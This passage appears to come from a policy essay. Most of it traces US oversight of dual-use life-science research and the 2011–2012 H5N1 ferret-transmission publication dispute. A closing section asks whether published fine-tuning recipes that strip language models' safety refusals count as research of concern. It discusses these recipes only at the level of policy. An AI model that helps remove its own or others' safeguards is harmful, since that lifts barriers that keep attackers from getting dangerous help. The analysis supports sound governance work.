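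"Reasonably anticipated" refers to what a competent scientist would expect, given what the field knows at the time. The outcome must be more than a remote possibility, but it doesn't have to be certain. The mousepox experiment shows how hard this standard can be to apply. The team neither intended nor expected to defeat the mice's immunity, yet two other Canberra virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that the team could have predicted the result. A reviewer reading the original proposal might reasonably have taken either view. A single review before the work starts will miss some dangerous results, so later policies have scientists reassess their projects during the work.

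"Knowledge, products, or technologies" means that a written protocol can qualify as easily as a virus in a freezer.

The most important word in the definition is "directly", which limits it to results that someone could misuse more or less as they stand. Without that limit, the definition would also cover a finding in basic immunology that might contribute to a weapon after ten more years of work, along with a great deal of other biology. In 2024 the US government replaced the word with a plainer phrase, "with no, or only minor, modification". Neither version specifies whose abilities the reviewer should assume, although an experienced virologist with a good laboratory can directly apply a result that would be useless to a novice.

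The 2007 definition required only "a threat" to public health or another item on its list. In 2012, the first government policy to use the definition raised the threshold to "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" and added national security to the list. Under that standard, a technique that could help one person poison another would not qualify, even if it could be used directly for that purpose.

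The definition covers deliberate misuse by other people, so it leaves out the accidental escape of a virus from a laboratory. It also has no test of marginal risk, the danger that research adds to what an attacker could already do. The scientists who thought the poliovirus paper gave a bioterrorist no obvious advantage were judging marginal risk. A reviewer could consider it when deciding whether a result poses a "threat", but the wording doesn't require it.

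NSABB meant the category to be small and restrictions on publication to be even rarer. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2008) and other groups agreed in a joint letter that any restriction on scientific communication should be a rare exception. They also asked for much more outreach to scientists before oversight began.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government turned the definition into policy in March 2012, during a dispute over two papers on H5N1 influenza. To make it easier to apply, officials added a list. A federally funded project counted as dual-use research of concern, or DURC, only if it passed three tests:

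1. It involved at least one of 15 named agents and toxins, which included Ebola virus, smallpox virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague.
2. Reviewers expected it to produce at least one of seven effects. These were almost the same as the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy.
3. It met the definition itself.

If a project met all three criteria, the agency funding it and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment or checking on it more often. If no plan was good enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications, classify the work or stop funding it.

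A September 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for the first assessment. A scientist working with any of the 15 agents had to refer the work to an institutional review entity, a panel of at least five people. The rules also covered privately funded projects if the institution received federal money for life-science research.

A list is clear, because scientists know whether they are working with plague bacteria. But it misses whatever its writers didn't think to include. The 2012 policy didn't cover the mousepox and poliovirus experiments that had started the discussion, because neither virus was on its list. The SARS coronavirus, which had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, wasn't on the list either.

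### From misuse to accidents

Separate rules came to cover laboratory accidents. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked NSABB for advice. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and most of it is not especially dangerous. In its May 2016 report, NSABB singled out the small part that could produce a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It recommended extra review before such work was funded, and concluded that some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify their risks.

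The government adopted much of this advice in its 2017 framework for potential pandemic pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services began to review proposals for research likely to create or enhance such a pathogen, and funding resumed. The framework exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of naturally circulating viruses.

As concern shifted from misuse to accidents, a different kind of control made sense. When the danger lies in the information, withholding part of a paper may help, at least for a while, but it cannot prevent a virus from escaping a laboratory and infecting people. To prevent that, officials have to stop the experiment or make sure the laboratory can contain the virus.

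In March 2023 NSABB reported that both sets of rules were too narrow. It wanted DURC oversight to cover any human, animal or plant pathogen instead of 15 agents, and pandemic reviews to cover pathogens that would be moderately, not just highly, transmissible or virulent. It also opposed the blanket exemptions for vaccine and monitoring work.

The government's next policy, issued in May 2024, combined the two sets of rules. DURC became Category 1, and the policy kept a list for it but made the list much longer. Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the accompanying guidance provided for a multidisciplinary body to review those proposals at department level. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

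This system was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" for work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. According to NIH instructions that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers in June, NIH would end support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else at least until a new policy was in place.

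NIH stopped about 40 projects, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The table summarises how the scope of US policy has changed.

| Policy | Agents covered | What brought research under it | Main consequence |
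|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven effects, plus the DURC definition | A plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Creating or enhancing a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Departmental review before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus pathogens with pandemic potential | One of nine outcomes for Category 1 or four for Category 2, plus an assessment of the danger | Institutional review, and departmental review for Category 2 |
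| 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | One of seven outcomes, plus possible "significant negative societal consequences" | A funding ban or independent review |

### The July 2026 policy

The replacement policy took more than a year. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight set out in 2012, 2014 and 2017. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes it as one clear standard in place of several complex and subjective policies.

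The new policy drops the list of agents. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as an approach centred on the potential consequences of research. The policy would now cover a mousepox experiment. Synthesising poliovirus probably would not match any of the seven outcomes, because polio has not been eradicated and the laboratory copy was no more dangerous than the natural virus.

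The research must both produce one of the seven outcomes and be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar critical system. One of the policy's examples is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly. The policy specifically counts the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, as enhancing harmful consequences. Some scientists fear these organisms could threaten all life on Earth.

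Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States or abroad. This is research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could have such consequences. Research that only "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies can still fund after an independent review.

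Suppose a laboratory proposes to make an animal virus spread more easily, in order to learn how it might start a pandemic. The researchers are seeking a prohibited outcome, so they can't receive federal funding if the consequences could be serious. If another laboratory wants to study how a bacterium responds to a new drug, and experts see some chance that a resistant strain will emerge, the proposal would probably go to review.

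The line between the banned research and potential dangerous gain-of-function research is not very clear. For research to have "the potential" for an outcome, experts must expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". That is a lower bar than "a substantial risk", but it is not obvious how much lower. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but the purpose section describes the banned research as work that nobody should undertake "in any circumstance". The text is also inconsistent about the risk-reduction plan researchers must write. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is permissible after review, yet according to the definitions the plan does not serve to allow that research.

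### How the review works

Before applying for federal funds, the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, must decide whether the work meets either definition and confirm the decision in writing. If the work might meet one, the investigator and the institution's review entity make an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. As under the 2014 policy, the entity needs at least five members, who must know enough to review such work and have no conflict of interest. The institution must also appoint an official who certifies that applications are truthful.

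If an agency wants to fund the project, the investigator and the review entity prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. These go to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review for an emergency or urgent national security matter. The agency makes the final decision.

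The board will be closer to government than "independent third-party" may suggest. Federal funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts in subjects from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. It is independent mainly in that the agency paying for a project no longer reviews that project alone. The board must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their research falls outside the rules.

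After funding begins, the institution must review each approved project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and inform the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's payment decisions, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from someone who obtained money through false statements, which could include an inaccurate declaration of compliance.

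These requirements depend mainly on federal funding. An institution that receives federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research and report any relevant privately funded work each year. The policy only encourages other institutions to do the same. Officials acknowledge that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere in the United States would require a new law.

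Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or any research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. Before funding other foreign work that might pose a threat, they must check that local oversight is adequate.

### Research on computers

The U.S. Government policy is less strict about computational research. It applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer work. But "purely computational" research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or individual of concern. Such research includes developing models and software, and even using them to design new biological agents.

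A design on a computer is therefore outside the ban until someone plans to make it. The words "not prohibited" don't settle whether computational work needs review, but it probably doesn't, because both definitions of gain-of-function research require work "with a biological agent", and a computer file is not one. Unlike the rest of the policy, the exception for entities of concern depends on who is involved and not on how dangerous the research is.

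The White House science office will set up a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with an open letter from a month earlier, in which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that keep bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. They asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA online to screen orders and keep records. Like the policy, their proposal would apply controls where information becomes physical material.

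### Lists, risks and vague words

Moving from a list to a general standard closes the gaps in the list but makes the rules harder to follow. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would complicate the rules. One of them, Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long argued for stricter oversight. 虎嗅网 reported that he thought the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

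The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could help detect, prevent and treat illness.

The Fink committee warned in 2004 that vague categories could drive scientists away from useful work. The suspension of tuberculosis and antibody studies suggests that the warning was justified, although those decisions came before the new policy. Clear guidance from the agencies could still fix much of the problem.

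That guidance seems to be late. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the review board and 120 days to publish their guidance. Counting from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October and 17 November. Another part of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, or until January 2027. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged research as paused. By early December, neither the board nor the guidance appears to have been publicly announced, and the pause continues until both are in place. Some projects have therefore probably been on hold for about a year and a half.

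NIH has proposed to replace the gene-splicing guidelines on which the Fink committee built its system. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a biosafety policy for all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October. The proposal covers laboratory safety practices and would not change the July policy's definitions.

### Doing research and publishing it

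Almost all the binding rules in these policies apply to doing research. They take effect when a scientist applies for funding or while an experiment is under way, and the usual penalty for breaking them is the loss of funding. Restrictions on publication have remained largely voluntary since the Fink report. Under the 2012 policy, an agency could ask researchers to leave material out of a paper, but classification was the only formal way to keep the results of government-funded research secret.

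Under the 2026 policy, journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual, but neither is required. If a journal advises authors to identify this research in their cover letters, the authors must describe the precautions they took and state whether their institution reviewed the work.

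Researchers have less freedom than journals do. In return for funding, they agree to a plan that can require them to notify publishers before submitting a manuscript, and can include other controls on sharing information. Breaking the plan could put their funding at risk. Institutions that receive federal funds must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, which could in principle affect a paper, a data set or a talk.

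The policy's definition of serious consequences also includes "an information hazard" among the possible harms. Read literally, this could let an agency refuse to fund an experiment because of what the published results would reveal, even if the organism would never leave a secure laboratory. Investigators must also consider "informational" risks when they classify their own work. But the policy doesn't define an information hazard or explain how to weigh one against the value of publishing, so reviewers will have to decide these things themselves.

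None of these conditions applies to a privately funded scientist at an institution that receives no federal money for life-science research. Even with government-funded work, officials have usually had to rely on persuasion once the results exist. In December 2011, for example, NSABB asked two teams to leave details out of their H5N1 papers.

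## The 1918 and H5N1 influenza publication disputes

NSABB had never before asked anyone to hold back results. In its first case, in 2005, it supported full publication of research on the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people.

In 2005, two papers reported research on the virus that caused the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919. One, for *Nature*, gave its genetic sequence, and the other, for *Science*, described what the reconstructed virus did to mice. The US government had funded the research, and in September it referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members had taken office three months earlier. According to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, the board, the researchers and the journals' editors all thought the benefits of publishing far exceeded the risks. Last-minute concerns from government agencies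 and the health secretary nearly stopped publication, but both papers appeared in early October.

The decision drew criticism. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, quotes a *New York Times* opinion article that called the published genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". Supporters answered that the techniques were not new and that the findings could lead to better vaccines and drugs. In a *Science* editorial described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at MIT, suggested that the review should reassure people because public agencies, scientists and journals had all taken part.

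The board may not have had enough time to consider the 1918 papers, though. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired it during the H5N1 dispute, later said he had "some regrets" about the 1918 decision because of its effect on policy. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that he wished the board had had longer to deliberate, since the 1918 papers raised many of the questions that came up again in 2011.

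### Two viruses that spread between ferrets

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that first infected people in 1997. In *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress, Gottron and Shea (2012) list 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths as of May 2012. The true death rate was probably lower, because these figures leave out unconfirmed infections. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and it did not pass easily from person to person.

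Health officials wanted to know whether that could change. In 2006 an expert panel advised NIH that experiments on the question were a priority, and NIH funded several projects. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

Both teams used ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Until then, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals, and some leading virologists thought it impossible.

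Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus worried people more, partly because of how he described it. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, before his paper was published, he announced that his team had made an airborne form of H5N1. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". It later became clear that none of the ferrets that caught this virus through the air had died. Nobody knows how either virus would behave in people.

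### The advice to leave out the details

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In October 2011, eight NSABB members received copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. They reached a unanimous decision on 21 November, and the government announced it on 20 December.

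The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, without the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. It also asked the researchers to explain more fully the purpose of the experiments and their safety precautions. The government would try to set up a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The equivalent in AI would be to share code for removing safeguards only with approved researchers.

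Board members explained their reasons in *Science* in January 2012 (reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). They thought the possible harm was unusually large because someone might use the results to start a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. They acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had been reluctant to withhold anything because he feared a slippery slope. He changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments, and did not want to "put a recipe out there".

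The recommendation was not binding. Gottron and Shea point out that the health department had no authority over publishers and had already failed once to persuade a journal, over a 2005 paper on botulinum toxin. *Nature* and *Science* chose to delay publication. According to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors would consider leaving out the details only if the influenza researchers and health officials who needed them had a way to get them.

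### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies agreed to observe the pause too. NSABB members had discussed a moratorium on communicating such results widely, but the researchers stopped the experiments instead, to give governments and other organisations time to decide what to do. They extended the pause and ended it in January 2013 (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

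The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The 22 participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, other influenza experts, the journals' editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the papers under tight security, both with and without the sensitive details.

The group agreed that partial publication was not viable for these papers. Nobody had a practical way to limit access, and knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details because the methods were not new. Participants preferred to publish everything, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the two dissenters on full publication were Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the work.

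The meeting is better evidence of the practical obstacles than of the balance of risks and benefits. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the large number of scientists present would tilt the meeting against restrictions. He thought society, not "experts who have a horse in the race", should decide how much safety was enough.

Sandman also pointed to WHO's interest in protecting the fragile Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which countries share samples of influenza viruses and in return share in the benefits of research on them. Some countries that supplied samples might see withholding results as a breach of the agreement and stop sending samples. In Indonesia, for example, H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, and officials there might well feel entitled to the details.

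### The second vote

NIH then asked NSABB to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March, members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the researchers, saw unpublished data on the naturally occurring virus and heard a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members present supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

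According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because neither virus appeared to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the results could improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparations depend on. The minority believed that Fouchier's virus was about as harmful as natural H5N1 and that his paper was "immediately and directly enabling".

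The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the modified virus was less harmful, as well as about how to weigh the risks. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data suggesting that it was. Keim said that even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about the uncertainty.

The majority still thought some information was too dangerous to publish normally. They wanted the paper to leave out anything that would help someone build a highly harmful virus that spreads through the air between mammals. They had changed their minds about whether these two papers crossed that line.

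Some critics, including Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, thought the meeting had been unfair. Osterholm objected to NIH's choice of agenda and speakers and called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless" (CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*). NIH's Amy Patterson replied that several agencies had given the briefing, that many members had found it thorough, and that Osterholm had not suggested any other experts to invite (CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*). The briefing remains classified, so outsiders cannot settle the argument about it.

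There was also a possible conflict of interest, because NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board and funded some of its members' research. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist on the board, admitted that he had thought about the risk of upsetting a funder, but said he had voted according to his conscience. Fauci called the idea that NIH would retaliate "preposterous".

The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

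### Why partial publication failed

The board had fewer options in March than in November. In GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), Imperiale said the government had first led members to expect a system for sharing the details with people who needed them. In March, he said, officials told them that legal and security obstacles made this impossible. The board's own report from November 2012 is less definite, stating that officials had not found a suitable system but were still looking.

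On either account, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the 12 to 6 vote does not show that two thirds thought open publication was the best way to handle Fouchier's results. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data.

One obstacle was export-control law, which restricts the transfer of weapons-related technology to other countries and can cover written information. Basic research is normally exempt, but in the United States the exemption applies only if researchers share their results openly. The two teams lost it when they agreed to limit distribution, which made it harder to give the details to legitimate scientists abroad. Foreign experts at the March meeting could read the revised papers only under special export licences, and they had to return their paper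 copies. The 2013 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* adds that sharing controlled information with a foreign scientist inside the United States also counts as an export.

Francis Collins, NIH's director, told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. For example, a foreign health ministry that received the details might have to release them to anyone who asked.

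Many practical questions were also unanswered. Someone would have had to decide which details to restrict, store them, check each applicant and punish leaks. The Congressional Research Service thought the government could probably solve these problems if it spent enough, since it already vets scientists who work with certain dangerous pathogens, but nobody had solved them in time. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the policy scholar John Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and told NSABB that a system for controlling access to sensitive details would be necessary, without effect. Keim said it was "not our job" to work out how to distribute sensitive information.

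The restriction would also have come late, because many influenza researchers had already seen the papers, as the biologist Richard Ebright pointed out in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. He thought safety and oversight of the experiments were more urgent.

*Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided not to consider removing key details from papers or limiting access to them in future. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for sharing sensitive results with people who needed them.

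Enemark later proposed a version of such a system for the European Union. A government could issue a permit to send a complete paper to a list of named scientists, and would also give it to every country in the Biological Weapons Convention. Recipients could check and build on the work, which they could not do with a redacted paper. But the proposal relies on many people and governments to keep the details private.

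### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also objected to Fouchier's paper, and some officials wanted to block publication, but export control was their only legal tool. An EU regulation required a licence to send listed technology outside the EU, and highly pathogenic H5 influenza viruses were on the list. *Science* is an American journal, so the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent it without a licence.

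Fouchier told NPR that once he formally submitted the revised paper, *Science* would have a right to publish it under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The Dutch government therefore had to act before the manuscript left the country.

Fouchier believed his work was basic research and therefore exempt, but he applied for a licence under protest, according to UNODA (2021). The government granted it on 27 April 2012, after a closed meeting with scientists and security experts. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court.

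Its lawyer argued that the methods were already public and that the team wanted only to understand how influenza spreads between mammals. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because letting them do so would weaken the country's duty to stop the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence.

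An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 on procedural grounds. Fouchier had received his licence and so had suffered no damage, which meant the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence.

The Dutch government saw the outcome as support for its approach. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, read it more cautiously in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said most people assumed that scientists still had to apply for a licence, but that someone who objected could go to court first. He also thought that publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally require a licence, even though readers abroad could see the paper within minutes.

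### The arguments for publishing

Supporters of publication mainly hoped it would improve surveillance. If health officials knew which genetic changes let H5N1 spread between ferrets, they could look for those changes in birds and act before a pandemic began. Fouchier wanted affected countries to respond "very aggressively" to any such discovery, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records.

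The board's minority doubted that this would work soon. Surveillance was too slow to catch a new virus before it spread, and H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory. Officials who focused on the published mutations could miss more important ones. Kawaoka partly answered this objection by suggesting that officials watch for dangerous traits instead of a fixed list of mutations.

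Vaccines were the second hoped-for benefit. Fouchier argued that researchers could test vaccines and drugs against the modified viruses in advance and save months if a pandemic came. Keim replied that existing vaccines and drugs were not good enough to stop one. His reply casts doubt on how much the research could achieve at the time, but it is also a reason to develop better vaccines, and the results might help with that.

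Supporters also argued that publication would add little risk. Fouchier and two colleagues wrote that people with bad intentions did not need their paper, since others had already published methods for making similar viruses. Enemark answers that a paper also collects scattered information and explains it clearly, so readers need less time and skill.

Both sides cited how easily others could repeat the work. The WHO group thought this made redaction pointless, while Casadevall saw it as the reason to redact. They had different readers in mind. An experienced influenza virologist could probably reconstruct the redacted steps, and a beginner probably couldn't carry them out even with the full paper. Redaction would mainly hinder people whose skills fell between those levels, and nobody had a good estimate of how many of them wanted to cause harm.

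### The arguments for withholding

Osterholm argued mainly that publication is irreversible: "You can't unring a bell." A journal can release withheld details later but cannot take back published ones, which is a good reason to wait when the facts are unclear, as they were in November 2011. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because delay is also harmful if the information could help prevent a pandemic. Enemark rightly objects that a pandemic, unlike some environmental damage, eventually ends, but the deaths it causes are permanent.

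Accidents were a second concern. If more laboratories had the methods, more might repeat the experiments, and some would be less careful than Fouchier's. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of a scientist somewhere becoming infected by accident approaches 20% over ten years. Fouchier replied that research had never started a virus pandemic, although laboratory workers had caught SARS. An infection would not necessarily lead to a pandemic. Withholding the methods could limit how many laboratories did such work, but it would not reduce the risk from the viruses already in Rotterdam and Wisconsin.

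The third concern was deliberate misuse. Fouchier thought terrorists would choose something much easier. Gottron and Shea agreed that anyone trying to copy the work would need knowledge and skill beyond the published methods. Enemark also cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the success of weapons programmes depends on management and organisation, which are hard to pass on in writing. These obstacles make misuse less likely, but a government or a well-equipped group might overcome them, and the harm could be enormous.

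Neither side could reliably quantify any of this. In its November 2012 report, NSABB concluded that such assessments ultimately depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

### The promised benefits since 2012

It is still hard to say how much good the two papers did. Their clearest result was that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which gave governments a reason to take the threat more seriously. Redacted versions would have included that conclusion too, so the case for also publishing the methods depends on what other scientists did with them.

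H5N1 has since spread widely among animals, including dairy cattle. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, published in 2025, argues that scientists need to study viruses that could readily evolve from those now circulating, and that strict oversight and public hostility discourage them from doing so. This argument supports the reasoning behind Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments, but it does not show what their papers contributed to surveillance or vaccines, or whether controlled access would have worked as well.

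The feared harms are just as hard to assess. Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper in an attack, which is mildly reassuring. But opponents of publication were worried about a rare disaster, and 14 years without one is weak evidence about how likely it was.

### A review after the work was done

NSABB received the papers about five years after the NIH panel had called for such experiments. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Keim thought they should have, because the projects aimed to change a pathogen's host range and make it more transmissible, and so fell into at least two of the Fink report's seven classes. The Congressional Research Service found that NIH did not recognise the dual-use nature of the results until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

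By then, the board had few good options. The viruses existed, Fouchier had described his in Malta, and colleagues had read the papers. Relman complained that the discussion had taken place "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". If reviewers had raised the problem at the funding stage, they could have asked for a safer design, agreed on a publication plan or declined to fund the work. They would also have had years to build a system for sharing sensitive details.

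NSABB had recommended early review in 2007, but scientists resisted the extra work and the government had no system in place until its March 2012 policy. Voluntary guidance had not been enough. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct and believed his project complied with it. Van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said it could make scientists think about biosecurity but could not tell them whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

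Early review need not cover much research. When NIH first applied the 2012 policy, it found 785 projects that used the listed agents and classed only ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Keim worried about who would do the reviewing, since the policy did not require reviews to include anyone without a stake in the research.

Some results will surprise even a careful reviewer, and van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised when its experiment succeeded. But the team had set out to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals, so a reviewer could have asked at the start what should happen to the methods if it could.

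## Whether fine-tuning recipes meet the definition

Read literally, no fine-tuning recipe is dual-use research of concern, because every version of the US definition covers only the life sciences. A recipe could still share the features that led biologists to single out a small part of their own work. The argument that some recipes do has four premises:

1. Experts can reasonably anticipate that someone will misuse the work.
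2. Someone could misapply it directly, with little or no change.
3. The possible harm is severe and broad.
4. The research itself supplies the danger, and an attacker could not already get the same thing elsewhere.

The premises about foresight, directness and severity come from the US definition, but the premise about availability does not. Scientists have still often relied on it when judging particular papers, as many did with poliovirus. Without it, a reviewer would have to flag a paper that only repeated a well-known attack.

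A publication must satisfy all four criteria to meet the definition. People publish five kinds of things as recipes: a general algorithm, training software and cost-cutting methods, the finding that training can reverse safeguards, a detailed method or working code for reversing them, and the altered model.

### Proposals to extend the definition to AI

The fullest attempt to apply the definition to AI is Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, which argues that powerful generative AI research should count as dual-use research of concern. They rewrote each of NSABB's seven categories for language models. For example, enhancing the harmful consequences of a pathogen becomes producing persuasive disinformation or stronger cyberattacks, disrupting immunity becomes outpacing the tools that detect AI-written text, and changing the range of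 hosts becomes lowering costs so that a wider range of people can attack. Cheap training was one of their main reasons for thinking the framework was increasingly relevant to AI.

Some of these matches are loose. Making a tool cheaper lets more people use it, which is different from letting a pathogen infect more kinds of host. Removing a model's safeguards is only a little like making a vaccine ineffective, because a vaccine protects the possible victim, while a model's refusal only withholds help from the possible attacker. A refusal is more like the lock on a laboratory freezer, and none of the seven categories covers removing that kind of barrier.

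A bigger difficulty is that their version covers nearly the whole field, whereas NSABB wanted a small category. This may be partly because of the definition they quote, which they attribute to the Fink report. It covers results that "could be directly diverted and/or pose a threat", so research can qualify because it poses a threat, even if nobody could use it directly. In the US text, the category stays small mainly because of the directness requirement.

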